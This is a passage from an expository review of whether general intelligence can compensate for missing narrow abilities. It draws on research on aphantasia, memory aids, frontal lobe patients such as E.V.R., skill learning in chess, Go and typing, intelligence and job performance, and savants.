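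Response times help to separate the two explanations. A man known as MX suddenly lost his imagery and then took the block test. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, his times rose as the angle between the drawings increased to 40 degrees, then stayed almost flat up to 160 degrees. He said he compared the angles between parts of the objects, which would take about equally long at any of these angles. He was as accurate as the controls, but *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?* reports that he was almost 40 per cent slower, so he seems to have compensated for his lost imagery with a slower method. By contrast, the times of the aphantasic people whom Kay and colleagues tested rose steadily with the angle, as the controls' did. That is easier to explain if the aphantasic people were still rotating something, but reasoning could also take longer at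 larger angles, so the steady rise isn't conclusive. MX's own results were also inconsistent, because in a later experiment his times rose with the angle for normal letters but not for mirror-reversed ones.

An experiment by Jianghao Liu and Paolo Bartolomeo seems to support Phillips. They asked people to compare imagined objects, faces and layouts, for example whether a beaver or a fox is longer. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports that aphantasic people were accurate in every domain, but slower in all of them except space. One would expect this if they had intact spatial imagery and used general knowledge for the rest. But they were also slower at comparing things they could perceive, so something other than the lack of imagery may have slowed them down.

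Phillips's proposal probably doesn't fit everyone. Jin and colleagues found some studies in which aphantasic people had normal or even better spatial imagery, and others in which they did worse on both kinds. The term "aphantasia" may therefore include some people who don't need to compensate, as well as those who do.

Aphantasic people show the clearest losses when they need the detail of a particular scene. Jin and colleagues report that they consistently do worse on tests of memory for their own past, though critics say that some of these tests are biased against people without imagery. When aphantasic people draw a room from memory, they include fewer objects and colours and rely more on words. They manage ordinary tests of short-term visual memory, but often do worse when they have to remember very small differences. For example, remembering a line as "tilted left" doesn't help them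 tell whether it was tilted by 20 degrees or 23.

### What decides whether a substitute works

An external aid has to present the missing information in a form that the person's other abilities can use. The note "Dentist, Tuesday, ten o'clock" contains everything a person needs to keep the appointment, but a description of a face loses most of what makes it recognisable. A photograph would keep the detail, but a face-blind person would still have to match it to the person in front of her, which she can't do. Diaries only partly meet this requirement for people with amnesia. Headway's *The impact of memory loss on people with brain injury* points out that people with poor memories find memory aids difficult because using them takes memory. An alarm solves much of this problem, and AI agents that keep notes also need something that makes them open the right note at the right time.

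Even a good aid helps less when a person has to respond quickly. In a laboratory, someone who needs an extra second to compare two shapes loses almost nothing. J.C. could look up a Thursday delivery at any time before it was due. But a greeting has to come within a second or two, and by the time a face-blind person has worked out who someone is from their hair, walk and location, that person may have passed or taken offence. A face-blind person may still manage well at an hour-long meeting where everyone stays in view.

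People can correct an aid or strategy only if they notice when it fails. Someone with face blindness who greets a stranger finds out immediately, but someone who walks past a friend may never hear about it, so she has little chance to learn which clues misled her. Someone with amnesia who doesn't write down an appointment won't find out until somebody calls to complain. People who don't realise how bad their memory is have little reason to write anything down, and damage to the frontal lobes can leave a person unable to start or keep to a plan that they understand. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a person with aphantasia who did as well as others on a test of visual memory, except when it demanded high precision, but who had little insight into how well they were doing.

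It also helps if people can arrange their surroundings. In *Memory Compensations*, Judd advises clinicians to check whether a notebook fits in the person's pocket, whether there is a pen with it and whether the person can hear the alarm. A face-blind teacher can give pupils fixed seats, and a friend can agree to say her name when they meet, but nobody can arrange a crowded street in this way. For people with severe and widespread memory problems, Headway suggests that organising the environment may work better than teaching them to use aids. A label on the bathroom door helps even a person who has forgotten it is there, because she sees it when she needs it. But somebody else had to think of the label and put it up, so in the most severe cases much of the intelligence that makes up for the deficit is other people's.

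## High test scores without competent conduct after frontal lobe damage

To compensate for a weakness, a person has to notice a recurring problem, think of another approach, and use it at the right moment. These steps draw on executive function, which also predicted better compensation in autistic adolescents. Damage to the frontal lobes can impair executive function while leaving memory, language and IQ scores almost unchanged. Someone with such damage may therefore lack the executive function that other people use to compensate. Psychologists disagree about how much general intelligence these patients still have, which affects what their failures show about whether general intelligence can make up for missing narrow abilities.

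### E.V.R. after his operation

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes patient E.V.R. before his operation as a successful accountant, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community. Surgeons then removed a large tumour, and he lost tissue from the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985.

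After the surgery, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt after starting a risky business with a man of doubtful reputation. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. Yet *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox. A Scoping Review* reports that he had an IQ of over 130 and did so well on some tests of executive function that people thought he was malingering. The change in his behaviour lasted at least eight years. Patients with damage higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, or on the outer surface, did not show the same impairments.

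A clever man who takes two hours to choose a restaurant could decide to always go to the nearest one with a free table. E.V.R.'s scores suggest he could have thought of such a rule. But to benefit from it, he would also have had to notice that he was taking too long, see this as a problem to solve, and stick to the rule the next evening.

Many patients with frontal damage can describe a sensible course of action but don't follow it. One explanation is that the examiner in a test provides much of what these patients lack, by choosing the problem, explaining the rules, and saying when to start and stop. Nobody does this for a patient deciding whether to trust a business partner.

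### Errands without reminders

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tried to reproduce this difficulty under controlled conditions. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), they tested three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored above 112 on both the verbal and non-verbal parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, an IQ test with an average score of 100. They also did well on tests of perception and language, and two of them did well on various tests of frontal lobe function.

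One of the new tests, Multiple Errands, took place in a real shopping street. People had to buy items such as a brown loaf and find the information they needed to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. The other, Six Elements, took place at a desk. People had to attempt all six simple tasks within a time limit too short to finish them. They also had to follow rules about the order, and nothing told them when to switch tasks.

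The three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as causes. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it to mind later without a cue from their surroundings. For example, a man sorting receipts might intend to switch tasks after a few minutes but keep sorting, because he sees more receipts in front of him and nothing that reminds him to stop.

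Later cases support this explanation. In *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, Chau, Law and colleagues (2025) describe Z.P., a patient with damage near the front tip of the brain and average or better general intelligence. While working on one task, he had to respond whenever a certain cue appeared. He often failed to do so, although he could repeat the instructions accurately.

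*The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* reports on a larger group of 45 people with brain lesions. They had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing something else, with a stopwatch to help them. According to Shallice and Cipolotti in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, the eight people with damage at the front tip of the prefrontal cortex pressed the key every 48 seconds on average, compared with every 32 seconds for the others. Those eight did as well as the others on control tasks that did not involve timing.

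The psychologist John Duncan uses the term "goal neglect" for a failure to act on a rule that one understands and remembers. *Binet's Error* describes his test, in which pairs of letters and digits appear in rapid succession. People have to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and change sides when they see a cue. Patients with frontal damage may know these instructions and still not follow them. Goal neglect can prevent a person from compensating for a missing ability even when she has found a good strategy, because she may fail to use it.

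### Whether their intelligence was intact

Duncan disputes that these patients kept their general intelligence. The Wechsler scale includes tests of crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. A typical test of fluid intelligence is working out which shape comes next in a series. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) reports impairments of 20 to 60 points in fluid intelligence among frontal patients whose Wechsler scores were in the superior range. For someone with a Wechsler IQ of 130, that would mean a fluid IQ between 70 and 110.

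Among healthy people, fluid tests predict performance on other mental tasks better than vocabulary tests do, so they are usually the better measure of g. If E.V.R. had lost most of his fluid intelligence, he was a man of average or lower intelligence with an excellent store of knowledge, and his case does not show high intelligence failing to compensate.

However, it isn't clear that E.V.R. had lost fluid intelligence. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, a 2010 study by Woolgar, Parr, Duncan and colleagues, linked such losses to damage in particular areas towards the back of the frontal lobes, high on their inner surface, and in the parietal lobes behind them. E.V.R.'s damage was to the underside and lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, so by this account he should have kept much of his fluid intelligence.

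But even this account is uncertain. Of the study's 80 patients, 44 had damage only to the frontal lobes. Shallice and Cipolotti point out that, among those 44, damage to the proposed areas no longer significantly predicted fluid intelligence once the researchers allowed for damage elsewhere. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* also cites a study that found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on a reasoning test from a later edition of the Wechsler scale. Frontal damage probably reduces fluid intelligence in many patients but not all, so researchers need to measure it in each patient rather than assume it is intact or lost.

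### Which problems remain at equal fluid intelligence

In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues, again including Duncan, tested how far a loss of fluid intelligence could explain the patients' difficulties. They compared 44 people with frontal damage to 33 healthy people of similar age. Both groups had estimated earlier IQs of about 110, based on a reading test that frontal damage hardly affects. But on a test of fluid intelligence, the patients averaged 91 and the controls 104. In a second experiment, 21 of the patients and 25 new controls took a wider range of tests.

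For each test, the researchers asked whether patients still did worse than controls with the same fluid intelligence. If not, the loss of fluid intelligence could account for the whole deficit. The table shows the tests on which patients did significantly worse before adjusting for fluid intelligence. The correlations are between good performance and fluid IQ.

| Test | What it requires | Patients | Controls | Correlation with fluid IQ | Deficit after adjustment? |
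|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | Finding a rule by trial and error, and finding a new one when it changes | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.61 | No |
| Verbal fluency (words) | Listing words that begin with F, A and S | 34.1 | 42.1 | 0.56 | No |
| Gambling (safe minus risky choices) | Learning which packs of cards lose money over time | −1.2 | 13.8 | 0.51 | No |
| Hotel (seconds off the ideal timing) | Dividing 15 minutes equally among five tasks | 585 | 319 | 0.25 | Yes |
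| Proverbs (out of 3) | Explaining a proverb's general meaning | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Hayling (out of 6) | Ending a sentence with an unrelated word | 3.9 | 5.0 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Go/No-Go (out of 3) | Tapping after one signal but not after another | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Faux Pas (out of 20) | Recognising when a remark is accidentally hurtful | 17.5 | 19.1 | 0.31 | Yes |

Card sorting shows how the adjustment works. The averages and correlations imply that people made about a third of an error fewer for each extra point of fluid IQ. The patients' fluid IQ was 13 points lower, which predicts about 4.3 extra errors. They made 4.9 extra, so the difference in fluid IQ accounts for nearly all of the deficit.

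The Hotel task is a version of Six Elements in which people spend 15 minutes on jobs such as sorting coins and looking up telephone numbers. On this task, timing was only about four seconds better for each additional IQ point. If the patients in the second experiment had also lost 13 points, that loss would explain about 50 seconds of the 266-second gap. Fluid intelligence therefore accounts for little of the kind of failure Shallice and Burgess described.

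The fluid intelligence test measures intelligence imperfectly, so adjusting for its scores probably removed slightly too little of intelligence's effect. Healthy people also scored close to the maximum on Go/No-Go and Faux Pas, which may hide some of the relationship between those scores and intelligence. These problems probably don't explain the Hotel result, because the gap between patients and healthy people was large and the scores had plenty of room to vary. But the second experiment was small, and only 15 patients took the Proverbs and Hayling tests.

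The gambling result is less informative about people like E.V.R., because only three patients in the second experiment had damage mainly in the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. Researchers use the gambling test to study decisions after damage to this area. Roca and colleagues suggest that a specific problem with risky decisions may be easier to see in other patients, such as those with damage to this area on both sides of the brain, as E.V.R. had.

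Later work also found that fluid intelligence explains only some of the deficits, but not always the same ones. In a 2018 study, *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored far below healthy people on verbal fluency (d = 1.30), and the deficit remained after adjusting for fluid intelligence. It was larger in patients with damage on the left, the side that usually handles language. The earlier study had twice as many patients with damage mainly to the outer side of the right frontal lobe as to the outer side of the left, so it may have missed a specific problem with words.

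*Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (2003) also found that neurological patients did worse than controls on the Multiple Errands test, even after scores were adjusted for intelligence. However, the study measured intelligence with the Wechsler scale, so the patients could have had lower fluid intelligence than controls with the same IQ. The Hotel result is better evidence because it relies on a test of fluid intelligence.

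### Finding a way round the problem

The Hayling test gives the most direct evidence of how frontal lobe damage affects a person's ability to compensate. The examiner reads out a sentence with the last word missing, such as "The ship sank very close to the", and the person has to say an unrelated word, such as "banana". This is hard because the obvious ending comes to mind at once. After a few sentences, many healthy people start looking round the room and choosing an object before they hear the next sentence. They then no longer have to suppress the obvious word and only have to check that their own doesn't fit.

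Shallice and Cipolotti describe a study of 91 patients in which those with frontal damage made more than twice as many errors as other patients or healthy people. They also gave far fewer answers that suggested a strategy. In a later study of 90 patients with frontal damage, those with damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe did worst and seldom seemed to have a strategy. These patients had trouble both finding a way to make the task easier and doing it without one.

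Roca and colleagues found that the Hayling deficit remained after they adjusted for fluid intelligence, but this does not establish that finding a way round a problem is separate from fluid intelligence. They used only three sentences, which gives people little time to discover a trick, so their patients may instead have had trouble suppressing the obvious word. Shallice and Cipolotti cite a 2016 study that also found a Hayling deficit beyond what fluid intelligence explained, though they accept that patients can fail the test for different reasons.

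In 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described an architect whose professional knowledge did not make up for this kind of loss. After surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe, he had an IQ of 125 and kept the basic skills of his profession, but he had to retire. In a simulated design task, he used his knowledge to set out the problem but did not get much further. Goel and Grafman thought that he could still fill in the details of an idea but could not move from one idea to a different kind of idea.

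Some people do much better after serious damage. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with a severe injury to one frontal lobe who took tests over eight years. His intelligence and his social and working life remained largely normal, and he had problems only when he had to do several things at once. The researchers think his brain was compensating. This fits the earlier observation that a second task can expose a substitute that takes extra mental effort. But his other frontal lobe was undamaged, whereas E.V.R. had lost tissue on both sides. Researchers could locate the damage well in only one of the three patients Shallice and Burgess tested, and that patient also had damage on both sides.

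### Which kind of intelligence failed to compensate

If general intelligence is measured by Wechsler scores, these patients show that even a very high level is not always enough for a workable life. They are weaker evidence if it is measured by fluid intelligence, because many had lost much of the ability that was supposed to compensate. Still, patients did worse on the Hotel task than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence, which shows a limit to how much it can compensate.

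The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra intelligence it would take to overcome this limit. After the adjustment, a gap of about 216 seconds remains in the Hotel task. At about four seconds per IQ point, the average patient would need a fluid IQ more than 50 points above the controls' average of 104 to match them, and hardly anyone has an IQ that high. The estimate assumes that the relationship stays the same far beyond the range the researchers tested, and a brilliant patient might find a strategy that nobody in the study thought of. But it suggests that even if fluid intelligence can make up for poor control over one's own time, doing so would take far more of it than almost anyone has.

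There is little sign that high intelligence before the damage protects people either. Shallice and Cipolotti report that frontal damage impairs executive function more in older patients, and that neither education nor IQ reduced this age effect. Studies of this kind also miss many of the worst cases. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* left out 78 patients, 60 of whom had little or no test data because they could not cope with the tests. Most of those 60 had very large lesions.

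One could object that general intelligence ought to include the ability to keep acting on a goal and to change approach when necessary. On that definition, the patients with frontal damage have lost part of their general intelligence, whatever their test scores, and their failures are weak evidence about whether it can compensate for other missing abilities. But then neither a Wechsler IQ nor a fluid IQ is enough to show that someone has the general ability needed to compensate. An examiner would also have to watch the person manage several tasks without being told when to switch.

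Outside help can make up for part of the loss. Tom Manly and his colleagues, who developed the Hotel task, reported in 2002 that occasional alert sounds helped people manage their goals in complex tasks. An alert can interrupt someone who has spent too long on one job, and that may be enough if they still remember what they meant to do next. It would have been less useful to E.V.R. in choosing a business partner, because it could have made him stop and think without improving his judgement.

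## General ability, practice and special talent in learning a skill

Like patients with deficits, but to a milder degree, beginners at chess or typing lack a narrow ability and have to rely on general ability until practice supplies it. Psychologists have studied how long intelligence continues to matter after that, and whether bright people can manage with less practice. They have also studied people of ordinary or low intelligence who become very good at one thing.

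### From reasoning to routine

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed in 1988 that learning a skill has three phases and that a different ability limits people in each. *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989) illustrates the theory with a computer game about air traffic control. The player has to land circling planes before they run out of fuel, and each type of plane has its own rules. For example, a DC10 may use a short runway only if the runway isn't icy and the wind is below 40 knots.

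Suppose a DC10 is low on fuel and the wind is blowing at 45 knots. A beginner has to remember the rule, conclude that the plane needs a long runway, find a free one that suits the wind direction and work out which keys to press. This takes memory and reasoning, so general ability should predict who does well. After an hour or two the player knows the rules, and her performance depends on how quickly she can match a plane and the weather to a runway. Ackerman calls the relevant ability perceptual speed, which psychologists measure with simple tasks such as crossing out every letter "a" on a page. With still more practice she has hardly anything left to work out, and the speed of her fingers should matter most.

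General ability is therefore a temporary substitute for the skill. It is temporary only if the task is consistent, meaning that the same situation always calls for the same response. If the runway rules changed every few minutes, players would have to go on reasoning, and the brighter ones would keep their advantage. Ackerman limits the theory to skills that depend heavily on movement, such as driving or the technical side of playing an instrument, and explicitly leaves out chess.

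In one experiment, 65 students played the game for three hours. Their average time to respond to a change in the wind fell from 16.2 seconds to 5.1. As they practised, their performance became less closely related to their scores on reasoning tests and more closely related to their speed on simple reaction tests. In a later experiment, 86 students practised for four hours. The average time they needed per plane fell from 22.2 seconds to 9.9, and the standard deviation fell from 8.8 seconds to 1.35. Even a student one standard deviation slower than average at the end took only about 11.2 seconds, while a student one standard deviation faster than average at the start had taken 13.4.

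The theory's middle phase has weaker support. Hambrick (1998) reviewed the eight experiments in *Ackerman (1988)* and found that general ability became less important with practice in six of them. But perceptual speed showed a significant trend in only three, and not clearly the trend Ackerman predicted. In the experiment with 65 students, even the decline in the importance of reasoning was not statistically significant. Correlations from a handful of practice sessions can't easily establish a trend, so these results don't refute the theory, but the three phases are less firmly established than the general decline.

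The decline has exceptions. *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition* reports that the link between cognitive ability and performance on a complex task grew stronger over training, whether people trained alone or in pairs. Perhaps beginners at a very demanding task are all too overwhelmed for intelligence to help much, and brighter people pull ahead once they have attention to spare for strategy.

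### What practice supplies

A clever novice can think hard about a decision and still get it wrong because she doesn't know which facts matter. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, an AI paper that reviews research on human experts, explains that experience lets people recognise familiar kinds of situation. They then know what to pay attention to, what usually works and what should happen next.

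Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect. The room was also too hot for such a small fire, and too quiet. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire had been in a basement he didn't know existed. Sotala thinks he might have worked this out with more time, so general reasoning could have reached the right answer, but too late to be useful.

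Practice doesn't always produce this kind of expertise, because people also need to find out when they are wrong. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon sees whether it was right. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. In the second group of professions, long experience may give a person little advantage over a bright newcomer.

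Practice can also overcome a limit in general ability, but often only for one kind of material. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student known as S.F., who could at first repeat about seven digits, like most people. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat almost 80. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. When the researchers switched to consonants, he could repeat only about six. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory without improving his working memory.

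### Intelligence in chess, Go and music

If skill removes the need for intelligence, the correlation between them should fall as people get better. To test this in chess, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (2016). *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) gives corrected figures, and similar ones for the board game Go and for music. The average correlation between cognitive ability and chess skill was 0.22, so ability accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in skill. The table shows how the correlation with fluid intelligence varies with skill level.

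| What the studies measured | Lower level | Middle levels | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess skill | Unranked players: 0.33 | | Ranked players: 0.10 |
| Choosing good moves in Go | Beginners: 0.21 | Intermediate players: 0.33; experts: 0.27 | Professionals: 0.18 |
| Rank in Go | Beginners: −0.03 | Intermediate players: −0.06; experts: 0.03 | Professionals: −0.26 |
| Musical achievement | High-school band members: 0.25 | University music students: 0.24 | Music institute students: 0.12 |

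Only chess shows a clear drop. The differences in Go and music could easily be due to chance, partly because the study of Go had only 20 professionals and the university music group had only 19 students.

The drop in chess is also hard to interpret. The narrower range of skill among ranked players explains little of it. Their ratings have a standard deviation of 148 points instead of the usual 200, which weakens any correlation, but correcting for this would raise 0.10 only to about 0.13. Age is a more serious problem, because nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were children. Researchers also measured skill differently in the two groups, using tournament ratings for ranked players and mostly chess tests for the others. How skill is measured seems to matter, since in Go the same people's fluid intelligence was related to their choice of moves on a test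 but not to their rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that a skilled player can steer a real game towards familiar positions, whereas a test presents unfamiliar ones. Intelligence may therefore still help experts with new problems, even as they get better at avoiding them.

Some very strong Go players have ordinary IQs. In two small studies of elite players in Korea, their average IQ was about 93, compared with 101 in the control groups, though the players had spent about a year less in education. Chess players are more intelligent than other people on average, but this may be because bright people are more likely to take up the game or stick with it.

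In a 2007 study of English schoolchildren who played chess, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found that in the strongest group, the children with higher IQs tended to be weaker players (a correlation of −0.51) and to have practised less. One would expect the brighter children in this group to have practised less if strength at chess depends on the sum of intelligence and practice, as in the compensatory model. A child of average intelligence has to practise a great deal to get into an elite group, while a very bright child can get there with less. This looks like practice making up for lower intelligence, though the group had only about two dozen children.

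Intelligence and practice may also strengthen each other. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019) compared the intelligence scores of 90 Austrian chess players with their tournament records over many years. Players with higher intelligence, especially with numbers, gained more from the same amount of practice. According to the University of Graz, where some of the researchers worked, numerical intelligence helps players calculate possible moves and gives an advantage that lasts into old age, but it does not replace practice. These appear to be the same 90 players who produced one of the higher correlations between IQ and chess rating (0.35) in an earlier study, so the finding needs to be repeated with other players.

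Even in chess, a special talent for spatial thinking seems to matter less than one might expect. Burgoyne and colleagues found that skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19) or the ability to imagine and manipulate shapes (0.13). Among ranked players, this spatial ability was almost unrelated to skill (0.05). Strong players may not need to be good at picturing shapes in general because they have learned to recognise thousands of chess positions.

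### Intelligence at work

For decades, psychologists believed that general ability mattered much more at work than these figures suggest it does in chess. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance at 0.51. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) concludes that general ability predicts performance better than any other ability or trait, and better than job experience. But years of experience are a poor measure of practice. Someone who has done a job for 15 years may have learned little after the fifth, especially if nobody points out their mistakes.

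The figure of 0.51 was also much higher than the correlations researchers had observed, which averaged about 0.25 in the older studies. Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of how well people work, and correcting for this raises a correlation of 0.25 to about 0.32. A second correction is made because employers hire only some applicants. If the people they hire vary less in intelligence than those who apply, the correlation will be lower among employees than it would be among all applicants. With a typical value for this difference in variation from the older research, the correction raises 0.32 to about 0.45.

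In 2022, Paul Sackett and his colleagues argued that researchers had misused the second correction. Most studies had tested people who already worked for a company, and the company had usually not used an intelligence test to hire them. Their intelligence should therefore vary almost as much as applicants' does, which leaves little to correct. Sackett's group left out the correction for such studies and got an average of 0.31. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that employers also select for intelligence indirectly, for example through qualifications and interviews, so leaving out the correction gives too low a figure. Both sides agree about the statistics but disagree about how strongly employers had selected the people in the old studies, which often didn't record this.

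Newer data point to a lower correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. The dispute over corrections can't explain why the observed correlation is lower than in the older studies. Work may have changed, or supervisors may now be rating different things, such as teamwork.

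Whatever its size, the advantage of general ability doesn't seem to disappear with experience. Among 10,088 people in 31 US military jobs, scores on a test of verbal and mathematical ability predicted performance about equally well however long people had served. This fits Ackerman's claim about consistency, since most jobs keep presenting new problems, but it counts against the idea that experts no longer need general ability.

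Employers might do better to test for the special abilities that a job requires. Studies usually find that these add little to predictions of job performance once general ability is known. *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* (Kell and Lang, 2017) argues that this depends partly on the method, because tests of general and specific abilities overlap and researchers usually credit general ability with everything they share. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Nye, Ma and Wee, 2022) points out that earlier studies mostly used the narrow abilities that overlap most with general ability, and finds that a wider range of narrow abilities did improve the predictions. Neither result shows that general ability can replace a special aptitude. An employer who hires only for general ability may still choose an air traffic controller who is bright but poor at keeping track of positions in space.

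### Whether knowledge removes the need for ability

In 1989, Wolfgang Schneider, Joachim Körkel and Franz Weinert tested whether knowing a subject well helps children who score low on aptitude tests. They gave German schoolchildren a story about a football match and asked them to recall it, notice contradictions and draw conclusions from it. Children who knew a lot about football did better than those who knew little, even when the experts had low aptitude and the novices had high aptitude. Among the experts, aptitude made no reliable difference.

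Knowledge could have this effect by making it easier to see what the story implies. If the story mentions that the goalkeeper had run forward for a corner kick, a child who knows football sees at once that the goal is empty. A bright child who doesn't know the game has to work out why the goalkeeper's position matters, and may miss the next sentence while doing so.

But knowledge doesn't remove the effect of ability on every task. In 1996, Schneider and two other colleagues had children sort and memorise football words. Children with higher IQs remembered more than those with lower IQs, even among the football experts. Words on a list have no story to connect them, so a good memorising strategy helps. In a 2002 study, David Hambrick and Randall Engle had 181 adults listen to simulated radio broadcasts of baseball games. Knowledge of baseball had by far the largest effect on how much they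 remembered, but working memory helped too, and it helped experts at least as much as novices.

Hambrick and Elizabeth Meinz call the idea that expertise removes such limits the "circumvention-of-limits hypothesis". They tested it by having 57 pianists play music they had never seen. Hambrick and colleagues report that deliberate practice, meaning practice aimed at improving, accounted for 45 per cent of the differences in performance. Working memory accounted for another 7.4 per cent, and there was no sign that it mattered less to pianists who had practised more. A poker study of 155 students had similar results. Knowledge of the game accounted for about 36 per cent of the differences in skills such as judging a hand, and working memory for another 7 per cent at every level of knowledge.

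An earlier study of 52 piano students at a music university found almost the same effect. Its correlation between working memory and sight-reading was 0.26, which wasn't statistically significant, and the 7.4 per cent of variation in the later study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. It is less certain that the effect is the same at every level of skill, because a study of 57 people could easily miss a moderate change in it.

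Research on geology provides some evidence that knowledge can remove the limit set by a weaker ability. Hambrick and his colleagues reported in 2012 that among people who knew little geology, those with better spatial ability were better at working out the structure of the rock beneath a landscape, but spatial ability made no clear difference among people who knew a lot. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that the task may explain why knowledge removes the limit in some skills and not in others. A geologist can look at the same rocks again and apply what she knows, but a pianist who is sight-reading has to take in new notes while playing the previous ones, and she can't work out exactly which notes come next from her knowledge of music.

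In 1986, Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker compared 14 experts at predicting the odds in horse races with 16 other regular racegoers. The experts' average IQ was 100.8 and the others' was 99.3, so the experts had evidently not relied on high intelligence to get so good, and they are often cited as proof that intelligence hardly matters. In a reanalysis, however, experts with higher IQs were better at picking the favourite (a correlation of 0.35). With only 14 experts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so it's unclear from this study whether intelligence helps one expert do better than another.

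### Older typists who look further ahead

Timothy Salthouse's 1984 study of 74 typists aged 19 to 72 showed that a practised skill can make up for a decline in a more basic ability. The older typists were slower at tapping a finger and at pressing the right key in response to a single letter, but they typed ordinary text as fast as the younger ones.

People type faster than they can react to individual letters. When Salthouse's typists responded to one letter at a time, they took about 560 milliseconds per letter, which would produce about 21 words a minute. When they copied text, they pressed a key every 177 milliseconds, or about 68 words a minute. They could do this because they read ahead and prepared the next few keystrokes while still pressing the current key.

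Looking ahead helps because a typist can prepare several letters at once. If each letter takes 560 milliseconds from eye to finger and she types one every 177 milliseconds, she needs to have about three in preparation at any time. If age increases the time from eye to finger to 700 milliseconds, she can keep up the same speed by preparing about four at once. Real typing isn't this regular, but the older typists did something like this. Salthouse measured how far ahead people looked by limiting how much of the text they could see. The older typists slowed down at a point where the younger ones still had enough text, which shows that the older ones had been using letters further ahead.

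Looking ahead is compensation in the sense used for autism and dyslexia, because the older typists' fingers were still slow. Like other substitutes, it fails when the task no longer provides what it depends on. An older typist who can see only one letter at a time cannot look ahead. Looking ahead also takes working memory. Meinz and Hambrick suggested that pianists with more working memory are better at sight-reading because they can prepare more notes in advance.

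However, the study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that any typist began to look further ahead as her fingers slowed. Perhaps typists with slow fingers who didn't look far ahead had left the profession, and the older typists who remained had always looked far ahead. The same kind of selection could explain why the less intelligent children in an elite chess group had practised most. To find out whether typists adapt, researchers would have to test the same people over many years. Even if the result comes from selection, it shows that looking further ahead is enough to offset slower fingers.

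### Savants and separate modules

Savants are people with a developmental disability, and often a low IQ, who are remarkably good at one thing. Some can say within seconds what day of the week a date fell on. This takes less calculation than it seems to, because the calendar has regularities. A date moves forward one weekday in most years, and a leap day adds one more. Over 28 years, this normally comes to 28 days plus seven leap days, which is exactly five weeks, so the calendar repeats. Someone who knows that 7 October 1998 was a Wednesday can therefore tell that 7 October 2026 is also a Wednesday. In the 1980s, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor found evidence that calendar savants use such regularities, although many of them cannot explain how they do it.

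General intelligence is relevant even to calendar calculation. O'Connor and two colleagues reported in 2000 that among ten calendar savants, those with higher IQs tended to be better with dates. Savants also often spend a lot of time on their subject, so it is hard to separate talent from practice. In the 1960s, a graduate student reportedly practised until he could name the weekday for a date about as fast as a well-known pair of savant twins. If so, an ordinary person with good general ability can learn this skill, but still has to practise it.

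The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a more surprising savant called Christopher. He could not look after himself and scored between about 40 and 75 on non-verbal IQ tests, but he knew some 15 to 20 languages to varying degrees. His talent didn't make up for his weak reasoning. He translated word by word and often didn't notice that the result made no sense. His verbal IQ scores were close to average, so his case is better evidence for very uneven abilities than for talent without any general ability.

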